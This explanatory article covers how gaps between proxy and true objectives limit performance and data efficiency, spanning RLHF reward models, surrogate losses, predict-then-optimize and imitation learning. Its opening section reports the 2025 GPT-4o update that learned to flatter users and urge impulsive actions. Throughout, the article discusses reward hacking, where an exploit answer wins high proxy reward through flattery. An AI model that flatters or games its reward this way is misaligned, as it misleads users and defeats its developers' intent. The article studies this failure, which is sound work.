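# How a mismatch between the training objective and the true objective limits performance and the data needed

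## What are a proxy objective and a true objective, and how is the gap measured?

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a training procedure optimises in place of the true objective, the quantity the designers want to be high. The two differ because most of what people want from a machine has no formula. For example, a company that builds a chatbot wants correct and helpful answers, but it cannot compute helpfulness, so it trains on something it can compute, such as user ratings. Statistical learning theory, reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards) and experiments with language models all bear on how much performance is lost through this substitution and how much data it takes to recover that performance, if data can recover it at all.

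In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it within days. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt during training, a set of reward signals rates each response, and highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. For this update the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that clicks can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but the company judges such trials partly by the same kind of clicks, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting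 a flaw in them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

More careful proxies have gaps too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe those in the usual sources of reward for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Human comparisons reduce varied, context-dependent values to a single score, and rewards from AI judges reflect the judges' blind spots. Automatic checkers score only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Even for code, the reward comes from unit tests, which are always incomplete, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

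### Policies, rewards and losses

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps a situation to an action. A chatbot's policy maps a prompt to an answer, and since the model samples its text, the policy amounts to a probability π(y) for each possible answer y. Training starts from a base policy π₀, usually a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text and some example answers. A reward is a number that scores an answer, higher being better. Write r(y) for the true reward and r̂(y) for the proxy reward. The expected true reward of a policy is the average over the answers it gives,

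J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y),

and putting r̂ in place of r gives the expected proxy reward, Ĵ(π).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy reward comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from human judgements. Usually a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose y over y′ with probability

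1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

A loss is a score for a model's mistakes, and lower is better. If a model predicts a rating of 0.7 and the user gives 1, the squared loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Training lowers the average loss on the training examples, in the hope of also lowering the average loss on future cases. When the loss that matters is hard to minimise, practitioners minimise an easier surrogate loss, which is a proxy objective.

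Regret measures how much true reward is lost because of the mismatch. It is the expected true reward of the best available policy minus that of the learned policy. Sample complexity is the number of data points needed to bring regret below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An example is the number of ratings needed to keep regret under 0.05 in 95 training runs out of 100.

Optimisation moves a policy away from the base policy, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far:

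KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₀ rarely gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the trainer maximises expected proxy reward minus λ times this divergence. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

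Best-of-N needs no training. It draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the base policy is at most log N − 1 + 1/N, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work. With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.6 for N = 100.

Coverage describes how well the base policy π₀, or data drawn from it, represents the answers that another policy π would give. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by averaging the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π produces. This average, the coverage coefficient, is 1 when the two policies are identical. A large coefficient means poor coverage, because π gives some answers far more often than the base policy does.

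### A chatbot with three kinds of answer

A small example shows how far the proxy and true objectives can diverge. For a single prompt, the base policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% of the time, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy 1% of the time. That last answer might be flattery that raters love but that leaves the user worse off.

| Answer | Probability under base policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
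|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right on 99% of the base policy's answers. Its mean absolute error under that policy is 0.50 × 0 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. But the policy that maximises the proxy gives only exploits, so its true reward is 0. The best policy gives only good answers and earns 0.8, so the regret is 0.8, the maximum possible.

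| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Regret | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.308 | 0 | 1 |
| Always good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.04 |
| Always exploit | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.61 | 100 |

Fully optimising the proxy leaves the chatbot worse than it was before any training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this is a general problem, because a proxy can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, while optimisation concentrates on the answers it scores far too highly. Best-of-N sampling tends to have the same problem, since a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that exploits the proxy.

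### Four measures of proxy error

The strictest measure is the largest error, the maximum of |r̂(y) − r(y)| over all answers. In the example it is 1, the full width of the scale. Designers can seldom count on this error being small. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Sampling can also easily miss the worst case. A sample of 100 answers from the example's base policy has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no exploit.

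Average error is much easier to estimate. In the example, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both 0.01, and they are equal because the only error has size 1. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared error, with answers drawn from the base policy, and call it arguably the most common formulation, though perhaps not the tightest. The average depends on the distribution of answers, so the same proxy has an average error of 1 under the policy that always exploits that error.

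Aminian and colleagues connect the two measures with a single formula,

(1/β) log E[exp(β (r − r̂)²)],

where E is the average under the base policy. As β goes to zero the formula gives the mean squared error, and as β grows it approaches the square of the largest error. For the three-answer chatbot it gives 0.01 at β near 0, 0.18 at β = 5, 0.54 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit. Turning up β gives rare, large mistakes more say.

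A proxy's largest error can be very different from its average error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a five-answer example with two proxies, each wrong by at most 0.9. The first mainly overrates two rare answers, so its mean absolute error under the base policy is about 0.05. The second makes its large error on the most common answer, so its mean absolute error is about 0.46. Maximising either proxy gives a true reward of 0.1 or 0 when 0.9 was available, but only the second would have stood out in a test of average error.

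Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. It is the main measure of reward models, and Shang and colleagues note that it is practical because it needs only preference labels, which people can supply, whereas squared error needs the true reward. Ranking accuracy ignores the size of a mistake and depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark can mislead when its answers differ from those the policy produces during training. The proxy in the example orders good and poor answers correctly but gets every pair with an exploit wrong, so its accuracy depends on how many exploits the test contains.

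Laidlaw and colleagues prefer correlation. They count a reward function as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits,

E[(r̂ − Ĵ(π₀))(r − J(π₀))] / (σ̂ σ) > 0,

where σ̂ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulator. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive as they normally do, which makes speed a sensible proxy for commuting time. After optimisation for the proxy the correlation breaks down. Correlation does have the merit of ignoring harmless differences of scale. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, its average error may be large, but it ranks every answer correctly and maximising it costs nothing.

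None of the four measures distinguishes overrating from underrating. The direction matters because one large overestimate can be enough to cause high regret, as Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) showed in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Wahi therefore tracks a signed gap, Ĵ(π) − J(π), which in the three-answer example rises from 0.01 under the base policy to 1 under the policy that maximises the proxy. Wang and colleagues define their proxy gap for single answers and with the opposite sign, true minus proxy, so figures from the two works need to be compared with care.

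### Which part of the regret can data remove?

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet divided the excess error of a trained predictor into three parts by cause. Approximation error arises because the family of functions the predictor is chosen from may not contain the ideal one. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, and optimisation error comes from stopping the training algorithm before it reaches the minimum. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their review of current theory, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, around the same quantities.

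Regret under a proxy splits in much the same way. Let π★ be the policy with the highest true reward, π∞ the policy that would maximise the proxy if feedback of the present kind were unlimited, πₙ the policy that maximises the proxy learned from n data points, and π̃ the policy that training really delivers. Then

J(π★) − J(π̃) = [J(π★) − J(π∞)] + [J(π∞) − J(πₙ)] + [J(πₙ) − J(π̃)].

The first bracket is the floor set by the proxy itself. It is never negative, and more feedback of the same kind does not change it. The middle bracket is the error from finite data, which shrinks as n grows. For a linear family with d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet bound their version of this error by a constant times √(d/n), so four times the data halves the bound. Under favourable conditions, the bound falls nearly as fast as d/n. The last bracket is the error from imperfect optimisation, which more computing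 time reduces.

Imperfect optimisation can reduce regret when the proxy is flawed. Suppose unlimited feedback would produce the three-answer proxy, so the floor is 0.8 and the finite-data error is zero. A trainer who never starts optimising keeps the base policy, for which the last bracket equals 0 − 0.492 = −0.492. The parts sum to 0.308, the base policy's regret in the table, which is less than half the regret of 0.8 from fully optimising the proxy.

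The reward model's error divides in the same way. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a bound on squared reward error that includes twice the approximation error and a noise term of 18σ² log(|F|/δ)/N, where σ² is the variance of the noise, |F| the number of candidate models, δ the permitted chance of failure and N the number of labels. Ten times as many labels cut the noise term to a tenth, but no number of labels reduces the approximation error. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides the error differently, with separate terms for concentration, generalisation and optimisation error, but the first two both come from having a finite training set.

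If the old reward model was too simple to express what people want, a larger one can reduce the error that more data can't remove. But Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family of models has more estimation error for the same amount of data. If the raters themselves prefer flattery, changing the model won't help.

### Noise and systematic error

Whether a mistake belongs to the floor or to the finite-data error depends on how the ratings go wrong. Suppose each rating equals the true reward plus a fixed bias b plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

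b² + σ²/n.

Collecting more ratings averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose σ = 0.3 and people rate 10,000 answers from the example's base policy, about 100 of which are exploits. If the raters have no bias, the exploits' average rating is within about 0.03 of the true value, 0, and the policy that maximises the proxy gives good answers. If raters reliably fall for the exploit, so that b = 1, the average is close to 1 instead, and a million more ratings would only bring it closer to 1.

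The same is true of comparisons. Suppose people prefer the good answer to the poor one 90% of the time, and a faulty interface flips a fifth of the labels at random. The good answer still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. It stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but its margin shrinks, so it takes more data to detect the preference.

Noisy labels can shrink that margin. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are noisy in the public dataset HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of labels were flipped at random, a 90% preference would appear as only about 52%. Some of the labels counted as noisy may reflect honest disagreement, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Errors are also more common on ambiguous prompts.

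Systematic errors push consistently in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will probably learn shifts caused by raters' condition while they work as if they were preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 0.12 to a reward difference moves an even choice from 50% to 53%. Few audits would detect a shift that small, but policy optimisation can then make the bias more visible in the answers.

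An experiment in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found a similar pattern. The system learns to predict human ratings by combining the scores of several judges, and the experiment corrupted part of its training data. With random noise in 30% of the data, R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, stayed above 0.50. Systematic distortions did more damage, lowering R² to below 0.40 when 50% of the data was contaminated. Because the amounts of corruption differ, these figures don't show how much more damage the distortions did. Having several people rate the same answer exposes noise, because their ratings differ, but it doesn't expose a bias they all share.

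## Does minimising a surrogate loss lead to the best decisions?

Even with unlimited, unbiased labels, a learner can perform worse than it could have because it minimises a different loss from the one we care about. Classification is the simplest case. A spam filter gives each email x a score f(x) and marks the email as spam if the score is positive. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for other email, so the margin m = y f(x) is positive when the filter is right. The true objective is a low mistake rate.

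Mistake counts are hard to minimise because a small change to the filter usually leaves the count the same, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, even among linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. This means no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large problem. Learners therefore minimise a convex surrogate φ(m), whose graph never bends downward, so training a linear classifier can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, e⁻ᵐ.

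### When is a surrogate consistent?

Suppose a certain email is spam with probability η. Giving it the score a has an expected surrogate loss of

C(a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a).

The best decision is to mark the message as spam if η is above ½. A surrogate is consistent if, whenever η differs from ½, the lowest C(a) among scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest C(a) overall. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call this property classification calibration and prove that a convex loss has it exactly when the loss has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0.

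The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all pass this test, but one of their examples fails it. That loss equals e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero, and for every η between ⅓ and ⅔ the best score is exactly 0. A spam filter trained on this loss would give the same score to an email with a 40% chance of being spam and one with a 60% chance.

### From surrogate loss to mistakes

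Consistency guarantees the right answer only when the surrogate loss reaches its minimum, which finite training never quite achieves. Bartlett and colleagues therefore prove a bound for imperfect training. Let R(f) be the mistake rate of f and R★ the lowest rate that any rule could achieve, and let Rφ(f) and Rφ★ be the same quantities for the surrogate. Then

ψ(R(f) − R★) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ★,

where, for a consistent convex loss, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − min C(a), with the minimum taken at η = (1 + θ)/2.

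The proof works one input at a time. If an email is spam with probability η > ½, the wrong decision errs with probability η instead of 1 − η, which raises the chance of a mistake by θ = 2η − 1. Among the scores that give the wrong decision, the lowest expected surrogate loss is φ(0), at a score of 0, and this is ψ(θ) above the minimum over all scores. The wrong decision therefore adds at least ψ(θ) to the expected surrogate loss. Because ψ is convex, its value at the average is no larger than the average of its values, so averaging over emails gives the theorem.

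For hinge loss and scores between −1 and 1,

C(a) = η(1 − a) + (1 − η)(1 + a) = 1 − (2η − 1)a.

When η is above ½, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a = 1, where it equals 2(1 − η) = 1 − θ. Subtracting this from φ(0) = 1 gives ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess mistake rate is at most the excess hinge loss.

For exponential loss, C(a) = η e⁻ᵃ + (1 − η) eᵃ. Setting the slope to zero gives a = ½ log(η/(1 − η)) and a minimum of 2√(η(1 − η)), which equals √(1 − θ²). So ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). This is at least θ²/2, so if the excess exponential loss is s, the excess mistake rate is at most √(2s).

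| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess mistake rate when excess surrogate loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.01 |
| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] | 0.14 |

The square root comes from emails that are almost as likely to be spam as not. If an email is spam with probability 0.55, a wrong decision raises the chance of a mistake by 0.1, but it can raise the exponential loss by as little as 0.005. Training can therefore bring the exponential loss very close to its minimum while the classifier still makes the wrong decision on many such emails. *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) gives simpler but looser bounds of 2√s for exponential loss and 4√s for logistic loss.

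### What the square root costs in data

Suppose the excess surrogate loss after n examples is n^(−1/2). With hinge loss, the excess mistake rate is also at most n^(−1/2), so 400 examples guarantee an excess of at most 5 percentage points. With exponential loss, the bound is √2 · n^(−1/4), and the same guarantee requires 640,000 examples. Halving the guaranteed excess takes 4 times as much data with hinge loss and 16 times as much with exponential loss.

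These bounds describe worst cases. Bartlett and colleagues show that no better ψ is possible, because for every θ some problem and some classifier come arbitrarily close to the bound. However, training may never produce that classifier. The curvature that causes the square root can also speed up learning. With a strictly convex loss and a small enough class of models, the excess surrogate loss can fall nearly as fast as 1/n, so its square root again falls nearly as fast as n^(−1/2).

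Low label noise also helps, because it makes close calls rare. Suppose every email is at least 75% likely to belong to one class or the other. At 75%, a wrong decision adds 0.5 to the expected mistake rate on that email and at least 0.134 to its expected exponential loss. Clearer cases add more loss per unit of mistake rate, so the excess mistake rate is at most about 3.7 times the excess exponential loss, which is a linear bound. For cases in between, Bartlett and colleagues use a noise exponent α from 0 to 1. They assume that the chance of a classifier disagreeing with the best rule is at most a constant times its excess mistake rate to the power α. The square root in the general bound then becomes the power 1/(2 − α). Up to constants, an excess surrogate loss of n^(−1/2) therefore guarantees an excess mistake rate of n^(−1/4) when α = 0, n^(−1/3) when α = ½ and n^(−1/2) when α = 1. The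 learner doesn't need to know α to get these rates.

### A good linear classifier that training misses

The theorem compares a classifier with the best of all possible rules, but real learners choose from a restricted class. A model that can't fit every input has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others. Training makes this trade-off to minimise the surrogate loss, which can differ sharply from the number of mistakes.

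Ben-David and colleagues use data at four positions on a line to show how bad this can get. In the version below, 10% of the data lies far from the centre and has labels that go against the overall pattern. A linear classifier gives a point x the score wx, with no constant term because the data is symmetric and a constant would not help.

| Position x | Label | Share of data | Hinge loss with w = 20 | Hinge loss with w = −1 |
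|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1 | 45% | 0 | 1.05 |
| −0.05 | −1 | 45% | 0 | 1.05 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 21 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 21 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 2.1 | 0.945 |
| Mistake rate | | | 10% | 90% |

Any positive w classifies 90% of the data correctly, but w = −1 minimises the hinge loss and misclassifies 90% of the data. Shrinking a positive w towards zero doesn't help, because the average loss stays above 1.

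Every other convex surrogate with a negative slope at zero has the same problem. At w = 0 the slope of the average loss is φ′(0) × (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1), which is positive because both factors are negative. The average loss therefore falls as w becomes negative, and every minimiser has the wrong sign. More data of the same kind only makes the learner more likely to choose w = −1, so the resulting error is part of the floor set by the proxy, even though the surrogate is consistent.

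The example depends on most of the data lying very close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues prove a guarantee for data that mostly lies further away. If the inputs are scaled to have length at most 1, and some linear classifier puts all but a share ν of the data on the correct side and at least 1/B from the boundary, then that classifier's hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν, because the scores lie between −B and B. The minimiser's hinge loss can't be higher, and its mistake rate can't exceed its hinge loss, so its mistake rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1%, that is 1.1%. With the same numbers, the minimiser of exponential loss errs at least 12.5% of the time in the worst case, since that loss grows exponentially on badly misplaced points. No convex loss can improve on the hinge guarantee by more than about a factor of two. In the four-point example, B is 20 and ν is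 10%, so the bound is 210% and guarantees nothing.

With two classes, a consistent convex loss finds a perfect linear classifier if one exists. This guarantee does not extend to more classes. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, prove that a multi-class version of the LogitBoost loss can miss a perfect linear classifier. The Crammer–Singer loss, a multi-class hinge loss that is not consistent in general, finds it. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* shows that for some popular losses, choosing a different class of scoring functions can fix the problem.

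### Bounds for the models a learner can use

H-consistency bounds apply to a particular class of models, which theorists call H. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, give the general form

R(f) − min R + G ≤ Γ(Rφ(f) − min Rφ + Gφ),

where both minima are over H and Γ is an increasing function, such as Γ(t) = t for hinge loss. G and Gφ are minimisability gaps. Each is the lowest expected loss of a single model in H, minus the expected loss if the learner could pick a different model from H for every input. If H contains every possible function, the gaps are zero and the bound reduces to the earlier kind.

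The gaps explain the failure in the four-point example. Each position has a fixed label, so a separate model for each position would have zero loss. This makes G = 0.1 and Gφ = 0.945. At the minimiser of the hinge loss, the bound becomes R(f) ≤ 0.945, which allows the actual mistake rate of 0.9. Training lowers the excess Rφ(f) − min Rφ, but the gap stays the same unless the learner changes the loss or the class of models.

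*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) turns bounds of this form into finite-sample guarantees by adding a standard estimate of how far the average loss on m examples can be from its expected value.

Mao and colleagues also prove that Γ grows as a square root near zero for convex losses with continuous second derivatives and positive curvature at zero margin. Their upper and lower bounds on this rate match. Under similar conditions, the result extends to the usual multi-class losses, including cross-entropy, the multi-class logistic loss that most neural networks are trained to minimise. Near zero, these smooth losses therefore differ mainly in their minimisability gaps.

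### Smooth losses without the square root

Hinge loss avoids the square root, but it has a corner, which slows optimisation. The optimisation error after T steps falls as 1/√T for hinge loss and as 1/T for smooth losses. For smooth losses, the square root then turns 1/T back into 1/√T, so their guarantee on the number of mistakes shrinks no faster than hinge loss's.

*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) showed that convex losses can avoid this trade-off, which many researchers had believed was unavoidable. For every target loss with finitely many predictions and labels, the paper constructed a convex smooth loss with a linear conversion. Earlier lower bounds did not rule this out because they assumed that the loss curves upward near the decision boundary, and a smooth loss can be straight there. The method builds the target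 loss into the function that generates the surrogate, and it needs a matching rule for turning scores into predictions.

*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives explicit formulas for losses that work with the usual rule of picking the highest score. Each loss is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined smoothly to a curved tail such as the logistic loss. In a close call, a wrong decision adds excess surrogate loss in proportion to θ instead of θ², so the excess mistake rate is at most the excess surrogate loss when H contains every function. Mohri and Zhong checked this on biased coins, computing both errors exactly for biases from 0.0001 to 0.1. When they plotted mistake rate against surrogate loss on logarithmic scales, the slope was about 1 for their loss and about 0.5 for logistic loss. Shrinking the straight part to a half-width of 0.00001 returned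 the slope to 0.5. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, the new loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%.

Linear-core losses reduce the extra data and computation needed because of the square root, but they don't solve the problem of a restricted class. They are convex with a negative slope at zero, so minimising them also gives the wrong direction in the four-point example.

### When predictions feed a decision

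A prediction is often only an input to a decision. For example, a driver predicts travel times and then picks a route. Suppose route A really takes 30 minutes and route B takes 32. If the driver predicts 33 minutes for A and 31 for B, the total squared error is only 10, but the driver picks B and loses 2 minutes. Predicting 45 for A and 50 for B would raise the total squared error to 549, but the driver would pick A, the faster route.

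Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train on the decision error instead. Let c be the vector of true costs, ĉ the prediction and w★(c) the cheapest decision under costs c. The SPO loss is the extra cost of acting on the prediction,

c·w★(ĉ) − c·w★(c).

This loss jumps whenever the chosen decision changes, so Elmachtoub and Grigas also introduced a convex surrogate, SPO+:

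max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w★(c) − c·w★(c).

With two routes, the loss reduces to max(0, d − 2d̂), where d is the true time advantage of the faster route and d̂ is the predicted advantage of that route. This is a hinge loss scaled by the time at stake in the decision. It equals 6 for the forecast that picks B and 0 for the forecast that picks A.

SPO+ is not always consistent either. Suppose that A is 1 minute faster than B on 80% of days and 6 minutes slower on the rest, and that the driver can't tell the days apart. B is the better choice, because A is 0.4 minutes slower on average. But expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that A is half a minute faster, so the driver takes A. A model that minimised expected squared error would predict the correct average, and the driver would take B. Elmachtoub and Grigas give conditions on the cost distribution under which SPO+ is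 consistent, and this skewed distribution doesn't meet them. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) bound excess decision cost in terms of excess SPO+ loss. The bounds are much stronger when the set of allowed decisions has a smoothly curved boundary than when it has flat sides and corners. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that a newer, robust version of SPO+ is consistent only for some values of its robustness parameter.

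### Fitting a model first or training on decision cost

A designer can fit a model of the world by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, and then choose the best decision under that model. RLHF usually works this way, fitting a reward model first. Alternatively, the designer can pick the parameters whose decisions would have led to the lowest loss on past data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows that the better approach depends on whether the model is correct.

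One of their test problems is the newsvendor, a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Suppose each unsold item costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9, so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. The shop assumes demand follows an exponential distribution, whose 90th percentile is 2.3 times the mean. The table gives each method's extra daily cost after n days of data, for large n.

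| True demand | Method | Order with unlimited data | Extra cost with unlimited data | Average further cost from finite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 50 | Fit first | 115 | 0 | 133/n |
| Exponential, mean 50 | Train on cost | 115 | 0 | 225/n |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | Fit first | 115 | 20.1 | about 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | Train on cost | 90 | 0 | 45/n |

When the model is correct, both methods approach the best order, but training on cost needs about 70% more data to match fitting first. Near the best parameters, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the estimation error, and by the Cramér–Rao bound no standard estimator has a smaller error in large samples than maximum likelihood. Fitting first uses the size of every day's demand to estimate the mean. Training on cost looks for the order that demand stays below on 90% of days, ignoring how far above or below it each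 day's demand fell. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, in large samples, fitting first is never more likely than training on cost to exceed any given level of regret.

When the model is wrong, the two methods give different parameters. Maximum likelihood finds the distribution in the model family that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Its mean of 50 is correct, but it leads the shop to order 115 items although demand never exceeds 100, and more data can't remove the resulting extra cost. Training on cost gives an incorrect mean of 39 but leads to the best order, 90. In general, training on cost reaches the lowest cost available within the model family, which may still be above the true optimum.

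The gap can be wider when costs are linear in the decision, as in route choice. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that if the model is correct and near-ties between decisions are rare enough, the regret of fitting first can fall at a faster rate in n.

Real models are rarely exactly right, and in the 2023 theory the slightest model error reverses which method is better. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) replaces this jump with a gradual comparison. With unlimited data, training on cost does at least as well as fitting first. It also avoids a random error of order 1/√n that fitting first can have when the model is wrong. When the model is nearly correct, fitting first has the smaller error of order 1/n, which saves about 92/n a day in the shop with exponential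 demand. If a slightly wrong demand curve added 0.1 a day to the cost of fitting first, that method would still do better on average for roughly the first 900 days of data.

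## Why do small prediction errors grow over long sequences?

The newsvendor makes one decision a day. A language model makes hundreds in a row, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Most of its training is next-token prediction. The model reads a text that somebody else wrote, up to some point, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that really came next. For a prompt x and a text y₁ … y_H, the loss is

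Σ log(1/π(y_h | x, y₁ … y_{h−1})),

where the sum runs over the H tokens of the text. H is the horizon, and the average of this log loss over texts is the cross-entropy.

Behaviour cloning applies the same method to other tasks. For example, a driving policy learns to predict what an expert driver did in each situation the expert met. In both cases the loss is a proxy objective, because it scores one step at a time, given the expert's earlier steps, whereas the user cares about the whole text or journey that the model produces on its own.

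### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a driving policy picks the wrong action 0.1% of the time in the situations an expert meets. One mistake may take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove. The training data has no examples from there, so the policy makes more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these compounding errors lead to a regret bound that grows with the square of the number of steps.

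Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in the expert's situations, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step h is at most ε, and that mistake loses at most the remaining H − h + 1 rewards. Summing over all H steps gives a regret of at most εH(H + 1)/2. Regret also can't exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as min{H, εH²}, up to a constant.

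If a car has a probability ε = 0.001 of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it loses on average 4.9 of 100 rewards on a journey of 100 steps, but 368 of 1,000 on a journey of 1,000 steps. If it could recover at once, it would lose on average 0.1 rewards on the shorter journey and 1 on the longer one.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction. In a well-known later version, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what it should have done, so the data includes the learner's own mistakes. This helps most when the expert can recover from a single wrong action with little loss. It also requires an expert to be available during training, which many projects can't afford.

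### When the model class contains the expert

The quadratic bound comes from counting wrong steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that log loss does better. Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, the expert's policy is deterministic, and it is one of the |Π| policies that the learner can choose from. With n demonstrations, the standard bound for a learner that minimises wrong steps is of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n. For log loss the regret is at most

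8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, and H has disappeared. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is because the log losses of a sequence add up to the negative log of the probability that the policy takes every one of the expert's actions. Minimising the sum is therefore maximum likelihood for whole sequences, and each sequence counts as one observation however long it is. The proof then considers the probability that the expert and the learned policy disagree anywhere in an episode. They face the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The learned policy loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement, and at most R in any other.

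The policy class Π must also not grow with the horizon H. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, but if a policy has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the regret bound grows linearly with H. No algorithm can improve on that in general, even one that queries the expert during training. When the expert acts partly at random, regret falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and with rewards at every step n may have to grow with H².

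Foster and colleagues tested this by training an expert network, then training a second network with the same architecture from random weights to imitate it. This ensured that the second network could represent the expert. For a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, regret stayed level or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Regret rose when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

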